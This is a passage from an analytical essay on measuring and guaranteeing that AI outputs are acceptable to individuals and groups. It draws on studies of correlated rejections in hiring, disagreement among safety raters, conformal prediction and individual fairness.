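Toups and colleagues also looked at what happened when services improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service made fewer errors on WAIMAI, a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative. It corrected 78 errors on texts that the other two services also got wrong, but it made 78 new errors on other texts that they got wrong, so the number that all three got wrong stayed the same. Similarly, average acceptance could rise without shrinking a persistent minority, and a developer who tracks only the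 average wouldn't notice.

### What should count as chance?

Some recordings are noisy, and any service would struggle with them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the apparent similarity between AI models could similarly arise because some questions are harder than others. They reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models' answers were strongly correlated relative to a baseline based only on each model's accuracy. When the baseline also included question difficulty, most of this correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

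This objection is serious for anyone who uses the ratio as proof that models share a flaw, but much less so for an auditor looking for a persistent minority. A hard question in that data corresponds to a hard-to-please person in an acceptance table, so a baseline that adjusts for how hard each person is to please removes exactly what the auditor wants to measure. Toups and colleagues defend the simple baseline on related grounds, arguing that the consequences for the people affected are the same whether or not their cases were difficult.

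A different result from Jo and colleagues does apply to acceptance audits. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they couldn't distinguish the excess correlation from noise. It appeared only after they added more varied models. They recommend a diverse and representative selection of models and questions. For an acceptance audit, this means drawing people and outputs from the full range that the promise covers. If every output in the audit concerns abortion, r may be high because people hold firm views on abortion, and it gives little evidence of how they would judge help with a spreadsheet.

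### Four million job applications

The largest measurement of repeated rejection by a deployed AI system comes from hiring, where the models reject people. It shows how the method works and how strongly rejections can cluster, but learning how people judge AI outputs requires studies in which people rate those outputs.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants by how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, which the paper counts as rejections because employers are unlikely to consider those applicants further.

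About 84 percent of applicants applied only once, so they provide no information about repeated rejection. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent, or about 20 people, from all ten. The evidence is firmer for the larger group of 35,712 people who applied to four positions. The models rejected 10 percent of them from all four.

Bommasani and colleagues calculate how often different applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected, given each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, individual applicants were rejected from all the positions they applied to more often than this baseline, by much more than chance could explain. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would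 about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten.

The beta-binomial model gives a rough estimate of r. With 41.8 percent rejection, it matches the 10 percent figure for four applications if r is a little above 0.2. With the same r, about 2.5 percent of people would fail at all ten applications, somewhat less than the observed 4 percent. One possible explanation is that people who keep getting rejected have more reason to keep applying, so they may be overrepresented among those who apply ten times. This could push the observed rate above the baseline even if every decision were independent. An audit of a chatbot could have the opposite problem, because dissatisfied users may leave. To avoid both problems, the auditor should fix the number of outputs in advance and follow up with everyone who drops out.

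Some of the clustering in hiring occurs because applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so different models judge them on the same results. In 42 cases, different employers even used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so the data don't show whether the people rejected everywhere they applied would have been good at the jobs.

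Bommasani and colleagues also compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The results of that experiment were close to what would be expected if rejections were independent. Among fictitious applicants with two applications, 58.2 percent got no response, against a prediction of 57.7 percent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess clustering may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

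This comparison is weaker than it looks. It doesn't cleanly separate humans from machines, because some of the 108 companies probably used screening software too. Kline and colleagues also designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removes many of the differences that would make employers repeatedly reject the same real person. To identify repeat applicants, Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and certain other traits as one person. Human judgments can also cluster. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists were more likely than the models to both be right or both be wrong.

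The strongest evidence that the clustering in the pymetrics data is real comes from a simulation, because Bommasani and colleagues could set the number of applications. They ran 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 models, and no applicant failed with every model. For more realism, they then limited each applicant to the models that person had actually faced and others that shared at least one applicant with those, which left an average of 145 models per person. Each applicant had to apply to 25 of these models before fewer than 1 in 1,000 failed everywhere they applied, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

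The 99.9 percent chance of success with 25 applications is an average over the whole sample, so it doesn't hold for every applicant. The least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models. If that person applied to 25 of the models at random, all 25 would reject them about 6 percent of the time.

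## Do the same people reject AI outputs in practice?

To a considerable extent, the same people do keep rejecting AI outputs. When the same people judge hundreds of chatbot conversations for safety, some reject far more than others, and differences between people explain nearly as much of the variation in judgments as differences between conversations. Most of this evidence comes from conversations where someone was trying to provoke the chatbot, so it is a better guide to disputed outputs than to outputs that 90 percent of people accept.

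### Hundreds of ratings per person

For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues recruited 96 people in India and the United States to judge 990 such conversations. About 40 people judged each conversation, so each person judged roughly 400, answering 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. For around a quarter of the conversations, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly equal, so those replies would fall far short of a 90 percent bound.

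Four months later, Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 96 people, 19 of whom had taken part the first time. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. In a one-week audit, a passing mood or a temporary misunderstanding can therefore look like a settled view. Asking about some of the outputs again a few months later would help tell them apart. Nineteen people are too few, however, to show how common such reversals are.

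*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combines both rounds with a third, in which 104 people in the United States each rated the same 350 new conversations. The combined data cover 252 people, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 ratings, or 400 per person. Homan and colleagues count 13 returning raters in the first two rounds instead of 19. They count a rating as "unsafe" if the person answered "unsafe" to any of the 16 to 24 questions, which makes it easy to reject a conversation.

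Their simplest statistical model assigns each conversation a level of offensiveness and each rater a level of strictness, and treats the rest of the variation as noise. The published estimates imply that, on a hidden continuous scale, about 32 percent of the variation comes from differences between conversations, 28 percent from differences between raters and 40 percent from noise. For the yes-or-no rating of "unsafe", the same estimates give an intraclass correlation of about 0.17, slightly lower than the rough figure for the hiring data. About 27 percent of ratings would be "unsafe", but roughly one rater in eight would call more than half of the conversations unsafe.

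Carelessness doesn't explain all of the remainder. The model gives each person a single level of strictness, so a consistent objection to one topic would show up mostly as noise. Homan and colleagues acknowledge they did not explore more complex relationships between raters and conversations.

### What would remain under a 90 percent bound?

An auditor would most like to know how often each person rejects outputs that at least 90 percent of people accept, and how those rates are distributed across people. None of the rater studies discussed here includes that distribution among its main results.

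Homan and colleagues' estimates allow a rough reconstruction. If conversations and raters both vary along a bell curve, as the model assumes, about a fifth of the conversations would get "unsafe" ratings from no more than 10 percent of people. Treating those conversations as the outputs that pass, and "unsafe" as a rejection, gives the estimates in the last column:

| Fraction of passing outputs that a person rejects | Share of people the bound allows | Estimate from the model |
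|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth | Below 100% | 17% |
| More than a quarter | Below 40% | 4% |
| More than half | Below 20% | 0.5% |

About one person in 200 would reject most of the outputs that pass. This is far below the ceiling, but it would still be 5,000 people in a system with a million users.

The estimate could easily be too low. The auditor is looking for a small cluster of people who reject nearly everything, and a bell curve makes such a cluster unlikely. The model also doesn't show objections to particular topics, which matter if most of a system's outputs are about one topic.

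Anyone could check this guess by counting, because the data from the third round is public as DICES-350 and everyone in that round rated the same conversations. A researcher would only need to select the conversations that at most ten of the 104 raters called unsafe, then count how often the same people were among those who did.

### A thousand people, five responses each

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited many more people, 1,095 in the United States and Germany, but each rated only five responses. Participants scored each response for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering that was sometimes told to answer as someone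 who believes in patriarchy. Unsurprisingly, people disagreed about 85 percent of the time.

The design is good for comparing large groups but poor for finding a persistent minority. On average, only three people rated each response, far fewer than the 29 an auditor needs to show 90 percent acceptance. Each person's 25 ratings also cover only five responses, so by Tian and colleagues' formula, the estimated distribution of personal rejection rates can be off by 5 percentage points.

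Five answers are more than enough to estimate the intraclass correlation. Ali and colleagues fitted a model that allows each participant a personal tendency to rate high or low, but their regression tables list only the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. They do not report how much individuals differ, although their data and code are public.

Their ratings do show how much a person's decision to reject a response depends on the question asked. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, people also rated 21 percent as toxic and 34 percent as stereotypically biased. Someone asked only whether a response is acceptable must decide which of these qualities matters most. Two people could therefore agree on all five scales and still disagree about whether to accept the response.

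### The psychiatrist who gave 332 twos

The clearest example of one person rejecting nearly everything comes from a panel of three certified psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, giving 2,880 scores per person. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

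The psychiatrists still disagreed a great deal. Only about 27 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from disagreement among the psychiatrists and from measurement error. Jafari and colleagues call this figure an intraclass correlation, but it can't be compared with the intraclass correlation of 0.17 above, which measures how similarly one person judges different outputs. Theirs measures how similarly different people score the same reply, so a low value means more disagreement.

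One of the eight factors was how clearly a reply set boundaries and stated the model's limitations. On this factor, Rater C, a psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92 percent. Rater A gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4.

Imagined as a panel, Rater C could join 29 colleagues who all score like Rater A, with a score of 3 or more counting as acceptance. At least 29 of the 30 raters, or about 97 percent, would then accept each reply, while Rater C would reject at least 92 percent of the replies.

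In an interview, Rater C said that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or what other help they can get. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues studied only three psychiatrists, picked for their different backgrounds, so their results can't establish how common either view is. But the results show that a careful expert can have a coherent reason for a 92 percent rejection rate.

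### When researchers remove the dissenters

The larger studies might have screened out Rater C. Homan and colleagues flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, frequently gave the same response, or worked unusually quickly or slowly. They then inspected the flagged people's answers by hand and excluded 31 raters. Ali and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their recruits, some for failing attention checks or finishing too fast, and some for patterns such as giving the same rating on all five scales.

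Surveys need some screening because people click through them without reading. But 332 identical scores out of 360 look just like inattention, and only an interview showed that they weren't. A filter that flags frequent disagreement is especially risky in an audit of persistent minorities, because members of those minorities disagree often by definition.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used ratings of 350 conversations after 19 of the original 123 raters, or 15 percent, were removed. If those 19 were sincere and all rejected the same reply, their rejections alone would make it fail a 90 percent bound. They may well have been careless, but an auditor should retest or interview such raters before dropping them, and publish the results with and without them.

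### Why would someone reject most outputs?

Apart from carelessness, a person may have a high rejection rate because they use the scale more strictly than others, read the question differently, or hold values that conflict with the outputs. Each cause calls for a different response from the developer, but a table of accepts and rejects doesn't show which one applies.

A person who applies a rating scale strictly will rank outputs in roughly the same order as everyone else but set a higher bar. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) try to separate how people use the scale from how they respond to how bad an output is. In one of their datasets, a diverse crowd rated AI-generated images for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and trained experts followed guidelines to mark the same images as safe or unsafe.

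Mishra and colleagues check first whether each higher score from a group of raters goes with a greater chance that the experts found a violation, and second whether the group tends to score violations higher than harmless images. East Asian and Latinx groups did worst on the first check but about as well as others on the second. They could distinguish harmful images from harmless ones, but increases in their scores matched the experts' view of severity less closely.

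When Mishra and colleagues replaced the experts' verdicts with those of the other crowd raters, Black groups did worst on both checks, which they had not done against the experts. Raters can therefore seem insensitive to harm merely because they differ from whoever sets the standard. The first check also favours raters who spread their scores across the whole scale. Mishra and colleagues add that statistical methods like theirs can't explain why groups differ, and recommend using interviews or other qualitative work alongside them.

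It is easier to find out whether people read the question differently when a study keeps each person's answers to many outputs. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 350 conversations using the answers of all 123 original raters. They listed features of each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". For each rater, they used a computer to find a short set of rules that best reproduced that person's ratings. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the model changes the subject.

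Comparing these rules with ones learned from expert ratings showed several patterns. Some people rejected conversations because the user had written something harmful, even though the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others rejected replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Another pattern was rejecting friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, which could encourage the user to continue.

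Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to a misunderstanding of the task and the other two to an ambiguous policy. This seems reasonable, but the rules alone don't prove it. Someone who rejects a polite reply to a racist message may have misread the instructions, or may think such a reply is itself unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

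An auditor can separate the causes better by going back to the same people with a further task:

| Cause | What the auditor does next | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter use of the scale | Asks the person to choose the better of two outputs, many times over | The person mostly prefers the same outputs as others |
| Different reading of the question | Clarifies the question and asks again about the same outputs | Many of the rejections disappear |
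| Conflict of values | Clarifies the question, then also shows versions edited to remove what the person objects to | The person still rejects the originals but accepts the edited versions, which others may like less |

People sometimes change their answers for no reason, as the returning raters in Aroyo and colleagues' study did. The auditor should therefore clarify the question for a random half of the raters and have the other half answer the original question again. Only a larger drop in rejections among the first half would be evidence that raters had misread the question.

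Oesterling and colleagues tested edited outputs using AI models as the raters. When a model rated a text unsafe, they rewrote it to remove the features that the model's rules picked out, and in many cases the model then rated the new version safe. Sometimes the rewriting only added a disclaimer and left the harmful content in place, so anyone using this test with people would have to check the edits.

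Rater C's scores may reflect several of these causes at once. Rater C gave the lowest scores on average, which suggests some general strictness. But Raters A and C differed by 1.7 points on boundaries and by 0.4 to 0.7 points on six of the other factors, so strictness can't explain the whole gap. Jafari and colleagues consider the dispute over boundaries a conflict of values. Part of it may come from how Rater C read the scale, because Rater C was surprised that so few replies contained the explicit reminder, as if the scale required one. The case for a conflict of values would be much stronger if the instructions had said that suggesting professional help was enough and Rater C had still given 332 twos.

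### Do dissenters belong to a demographic group?

Often they don't, even when groups differ a lot on average. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70 percent of the Black raters and 36 percent of the White raters. Few outputs seem likely to divide people by race more sharply. Yet only 16 of the 61 who called it unsafe were Black, because there were only 23 Black raters.

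Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to give "unsafe" ratings. Race and gender each had little clear effect alone but had more in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

These demographic differences seem to explain little of why some individuals are stricter than others. When Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age and education to their model, along with combinations of race and the other traits, the standard deviation of raters' strictness fell only from about 0.85 to 0.81 on the model's scale. The comparison is approximate, because 44 people did not state their race or ethnicity and the two versions of the model may not cover the same raters.

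The gaps that Ali and colleagues found are also modest. Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If 10 percent of women rejected a response as toxic, about 8.4 percent of men would too. With equal numbers of men and women, women would make up only 54 percent of those rejecting it. People disagreed substantially about toxicity within every group they examined, and men agreed with each other exactly as much as women did.

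Prabhakaran and colleagues tested directly whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement:

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Generation Z | 0.166 | 0.172 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 |
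| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |

White men and Latine raters form somewhat distinct groups, but agreement is low everywhere. Asian women agreed with outsiders almost twice as much as with each other, so treating them as a bloc with a shared view of safety would misrepresent most of them. Some groups are also tiny, with only nine Asian women in the panel, so a few unusual people could shift the figures.

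One reason for the mismatch is that people with different backgrounds can share an objection. The raters who wanted the chatbot to confront users instead of changing the subject had a view of safety that people of any age or race could hold, although such a view can be more common in some groups than in others. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that Millennials judged this unsafe while older raters were more likely to accept it, but they warn against using such group findings to predict an individual's decision.

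To find a persistent minority that cuts across demographic groups, an auditor can identify the people who reject most outputs and then look for objections they share, perhaps with rules like those of Oesterling and colleagues. The auditor should then measure these people's rejection rates on a fresh set of outputs, because some people will reject an unusually high share of the first set by chance.

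## Can acceptance be guaranteed to each person or each group?

A developer can guarantee acceptance to a group it names in advance, as long as the group would accept some outputs and an auditor can question enough of its members. It can also give one person a similar assurance if the auditor asks that person about enough outputs. It can't guarantee much to someone nobody has asked, unless it assumes this person resembles others.

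Statisticians have studied this question in most detail for predictions. They distinguish a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over people, from a conditional guarantee, which holds for each person. A 90 percent acceptance bound is marginal, so it guarantees nothing to any particular stakeholder.

### Right for 95 percent of patients

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each new patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. With a 95 percent marginal guarantee, these ranges are right for 95 percent of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if those patients make up no more than 5 percent of the total and the doctor is right about everyone else.

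Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, is a general recipe for the marginal guarantee. In its simplest version, the doctor takes four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the fall in blood pressure, using the records of some past patients.
2. Apply the model to 99 other past patients and note how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 6 mmHg.
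4. Give each new patient the model's prediction, plus or minus 6 mmHg.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds for any model, although a bad model makes the ranges very wide.

The 95 percent is also an average over the possible batches of 99 patients the doctor could have used. An unlucky batch might give ranges that are right only 93 percent of the time. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) contrasts this with a tolerance region, which comes with a stated confidence that it covers at least a stated share of cases. The certificate of 29 acceptances from 29 people gives the same type of guarantee: 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of people would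 accept. This guarantee is still marginal over people, so it doesn't extend to each person or group.

In the comparison with acceptance, stakeholders correspond to patients and rejections to wrong ranges. Conformal prediction can always meet its marginal guarantee, because a doctor can widen a range until it is right. But a developer can't make a reply acceptable to everyone by making it vaguer, so a 90 percent acceptance bound may be impossible to meet.

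An auditor can ask the same stakeholder about a hundred outputs, while the doctor sees only one outcome per patient.

### No guarantee for a stranger

The doctor would prefer to promise every patient a 95 percent chance of a correct range, whatever their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues recount proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population. When traits such as weight vary continuously, a method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

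Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. Suppose a new patient has a combination of traits that no past patient shares. People with exactly these traits might respond to the drug completely at random, while everyone else responds as before. The past records would look the same either way, so the doctor's method would produce the same range. The method has to be right 95 percent of the time in the random case too, so its range must already include, on average, 95 percent of all possible outcomes.

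The result also covers outcomes with only a few possible values, so it applies to a developer who wants to predict from a new user's traits whether that user will accept a reply. If the prediction must include the right answer with 90 percent probability for each user, it must contain at least 1.8 of the two possible answers on average. The developer would do as well by ignoring the user's traits, answering "accept or reject" nine times out of ten and giving no answer otherwise.

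A guarantee can hold for each person under further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues note that textbook linear regression gives valid ranges for each patient if the outcome follows a straight line with bell-shaped errors of constant spread. For acceptance, a developer might assume that people with similar traits accept similar outputs. The safety ratings analysed by Homan and colleagues give little support for this assumption, because demographic traits explained only a small part of why some raters were stricter than others.

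Barber and colleagues then try a weaker promise, in which the ranges are right for at least 95 percent of patients in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. The doctor can keep this promise by giving ranges that are right for 99.5 percent of all patients. Even if all the errors fall on a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, the ranges are wrong for only 0.5/10, or 5 percent, of that group. With bell-shaped errors, this makes each range about 43 percent wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better while covering every group of that size in every population.

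### What an overall rate promises a group

The same arithmetic applies to acceptance. Let r be the share of all judgments that are rejections, and let d be a group's share of the population. If the group rejects at a rate g, its rejections make up d × g of all judgments, which can't exceed r. Therefore

g ≤ r/d.

The group reaches this limit when nobody else rejects anything. If r/d is 1 or more, the overall rate promises the group nothing.

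| Overall acceptance | Group of 50% | Group of 25% | Group of 10% | Group of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The table gives the lowest acceptance rate each group could have. If the overall rate is 90 percent, acceptance could be zero in a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, while an overall rate of 99 percent guarantees at least 90 percent acceptance in every group of that size. In general, to ensure that every group of share d rejects at most a fraction a, a developer needs an overall acceptance rate of at least 1 − ad.

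For a single output, guaranteeing 90 percent acceptance in every possible group of 10 percent of the population is the same as guaranteeing 99 percent acceptance overall. If more than 1 percent of people reject the output, an auditor can put together a group of 10 percent that includes as many of them as will fit, and fewer than 90 percent of that group will accept it.

Over many outputs, the two promises differ. If everyone rejects 10 percent of outputs, every group, however small, accepts 90 percent on average, and overall acceptance is also only 90 percent.

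### Limiting how uneven the losses are

Between an average over everyone and a promise to each person, there is room for a promise that penalises unevenness. In Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, the starting point is that each patient has their own miss rate, meaning the probability that the range given to that patient is wrong. A marginal guarantee limits the average of these rates and a conditional guarantee limits the largest. Lᵏ-coverage limits the average of their k-th powers:

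average of (miss rate)ᵏ ≤ αᵏ.

Setting k to 1 gives the ordinary average. Higher values of k penalise large miss rates more heavily, and the share of patients whose miss rate is ε or more can be at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α at 10 percent, the limits are:

| Personal miss rate | Most patients possible, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
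| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

With one outcome per patient, the average squared miss rate is hard to estimate. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) had already achieved the k = 2 guarantee for data with repeated measurements of each person, where this average can be estimated from the frequency of double misses. Lee and Ren imitate repeated measurements by drawing random reference points, which can be the traits of real patients, and assigning two past patients to each. A pair counts for more if both patients resemble the reference point. The method then widens the ranges until the weighted share of pairs with two misses is at most α². The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers miss rates averaged over similar patients instead of each patient's own rate.

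In one of Lee and Ren's simulations, each case has a single trait spread evenly between 0 and 10, and outcomes vary five times as much in the hard cases, where the trait is above 8. The target miss rate is 20 percent. If predictions are centred correctly, ranges of equal width can meet this target while missing 7 percent of the easy cases and 72 percent of the hard ones. With a crude straight-line model, ordinary conformal prediction failed on a subset of cases, probably the hard ones. Lee and Ren's method reduced miss rates for most cases by widening the ranges for every case. With a better model that adapted the width to the trait, the two methods gave similar results, so the stronger guarantee had little downside.

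Lee and Ren also predicted the number of growth rings in abalones, a kind of shellfish, from their sex, size and weight. They used 2,000 animals to set the width of the ranges and 500 to test them. Their method, unlike ordinary conformal prediction, kept the estimated miss rate among similar animals at or below the target almost everywhere. They recommend k = 2 for most purposes, because higher values need very large samples to give ranges of a practical width.

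Acceptance is easier to measure in this respect because the two-output test directly measures the average of people's squared rejection rates. The k = 2 promise becomes a promise that at most 1 percent of people reject both outputs.

How hard this promise is to keep depends on the average rejection rate and the intraclass correlation. If the average rejection rate is 10 percent, rejections cannot cluster at all. At 5 percent, the correlation can be as high as about 0.16, and at 2 percent, about 0.49. At 1 percent, any amount of clustering is allowed.

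An auditor can certify the promise with 95 percent confidence by asking 299 random people about two random outputs each, provided that nobody rejects both. If the system fails, the developer has no equivalent of widening the range.

Lee and colleagues note that promising the full rate to every new person remains impossible when traits vary continuously, even with repeated measurements of the people in the data. Most of these methods assume that the people in the data are interchangeable, an assumption that fails if, for example, colleagues influence one another's answers. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) notes that no earlier method directly gives near-conditional guarantees for a broad class of data without this property.

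### Measuring each person over many tasks

Equal error rates across groups can give individual members little protection. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) describes a society split evenly between men and women and between blue and green people. An algorithm jails every innocent blue man and green woman, but no innocent green man or blue woman. The error rate is the same for men, women, blue people and green people.

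Kearns and colleagues therefore measure each person's error rate over many tasks, as when a pupil applies to many schools or an internet user sees many advertisements. A system satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if there is a common rate γ such that

P(|a person's error rate − γ| > α) ≤ β,

where P is the probability for a person drawn at random. With γ at 10 percent, α at 2 percentage points and β at 5 percent, at least 95 percent of people have error rates between 8 and 12 percent.

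If rejections replace errors, this becomes a condition on nearly every row of the table of people and outputs, instead of on its columns.

A system that guesses every answer by tossing a coin satisfies the definition perfectly, because everyone has an error rate of 50 percent. A system can also fail the definition because it serves some people unusually well, and could then pass by serving them worse. A one-sided limit, under which nearly everyone rejects at most 12 percent of outputs, would avoid both problems. Either version leaves a share β of people unprotected, so a persistent minority of 5 percent could still reject every output.

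The algorithm is a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor. Each person in the training data starts with the same weight. In each round, the Learner trains one classifier per task, counting mistakes more heavily for people with greater weight. The Auditor then raises the weights of people whose error rates are too far above the common rate and lowers the weights of people whose error rates are too far below it. The finished system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

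Because every task uses the same weights, the system can also handle a new task. It trains a classifier on the new task with each round's saved weights and again picks among these classifiers at random. This requires the correct answers to the new task for the original people.

Kearns and colleagues prove that the results carry over to new tasks and new people, but the guarantee is weaker for new people. On new tasks, every person whose answers the algorithm used in training stays within 4α of the common rate. When the people are also new, up to a fraction 2β of them can fall outside a looser limit of 6α.

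The number of tasks the proofs require grows with the inverse fourth power of both α and a second tolerance for accuracy. If both are five percentage points, this factor alone is about 26 billion. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees are vacuous for a dataset as small as the one in their experiment.

In that experiment, 200 US neighbourhoods stood in for people, and the tasks were to predict 50 yes-or-no versions of census variables from 20 other variables. As the limit on unfairness tightened, individual error rates moved closer together and the average error rose. Adding random guesses to the most accurate model also evens out error rates, but the algorithm did considerably better. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, errors were higher and less even than in training. The models still ranked in the same order from most accurate to most even, so a developer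 could use the training data to choose a compromise.

### What group certificates cost

Guarantees are much easier to give to groups that the developer names in advance. Barber and colleagues, for example, describe how a doctor can apply conformal prediction separately within each age group. If groups overlap, the doctor gives each patient the widest of the ranges calculated for the sufficiently large groups they belong to. This can work even for a very long list of groups if simple rules define the groups and there is enough data.

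The auditor can check acceptance within a group by applying the 29-person test to randomly chosen members. Finding the 29 may be the expensive part. If the group makes up 5 percent of the population and the auditor has no list of members, finding 29 takes about 580 random recruits on average. To be 95 percent sure of finding enough, the auditor would need roughly 760. Recruiting through a club or advocacy organisation would be cheaper, but its members may not be typical of the group.

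Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If 20 groups all fall just short of 90 percent acceptance, the chance that at least one passes the 29-person test is about 62 percent. To be 95 percent confident that every certificate is correct, the auditor can limit each group's false-pass risk to 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent. Since 0.9⁵⁷ is just below 0.0025, this requires 57 acceptances out of 57 in every group.

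Such a strict test will nearly always fail a good system. The last column below assumes that 99 percent of each group accepts the output and that the groups don't overlap:

| Test for one output | Answers needed | Chance that every group passes |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 29 of 29 accept | 29 | 75% |
| 20 groups, 57 of 57 accept in each | 1,140 | About 1 in 95,000 |
| 20 groups, at least 142 of 147 accept in each | 2,940 | 93% |

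Allowing up to five rejections per group makes the test usable at the same confidence, but it requires more than twice as many answers. For 100 outputs, the auditor would need 294,000 answers, and even more to be confident that all 2,000 certificates hold at once.

An auditor might want to save money by having an AI model answer on behalf of group members. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, but its simulation shows that a model can pass without representing a minority. The simulation had a larger and a smaller group of annotators who held different views. When the test pooled everyone's answers, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. The paper recommends variants of the test for researchers who want the model to represent each perspective. An auditor would therefore have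 to check the model against real members of each group, which would use up some of the savings.

A group certificate can be correct even if a persistent minority within the group rejects every output. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population and 90 percent of its members accept every output, the other 10 percent, or 0.5 percent of the population, may reject them all. Using smaller groups limits the size of such a minority, but smaller groups take more work to find and test.

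The auditor can also test a group of one person by asking that person about 29 randomly chosen outputs. A pass covers only the person's average acceptance across outputs, so they might still reject every reply on a rare topic. Testing a million users this way would take 29 million answers, and the developer would need new ones whenever an update substantially changed the system's outputs.

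## What does training for the worst-off group change?

Training for the worst-off group can make a model favour outputs that are acceptable to a minority the developer could otherwise ignore under a 90 percent acceptance bound. However, some of the outputs it favours don't meet that bound.

Suppose that 90 percent of stakeholders belong to a majority and 10 percent to a minority. A developer has to choose one of three shared outputs, which apply to everyone at once:

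| Output | Acceptance in the majority | Acceptance in the minority | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| C | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |

A and C satisfy the bound, but B does not. A developer who wants the highest overall acceptance picks C. Worst-group acceptance is the acceptance rate in whichever group accepts least. It is zero for A, 80 percent for B and 50 percent for C, so a developer who maximises it picks B. In a town of 1,000 people, if B replaces C, 40 more people in the minority accept the output and 135 fewer in the majority do.

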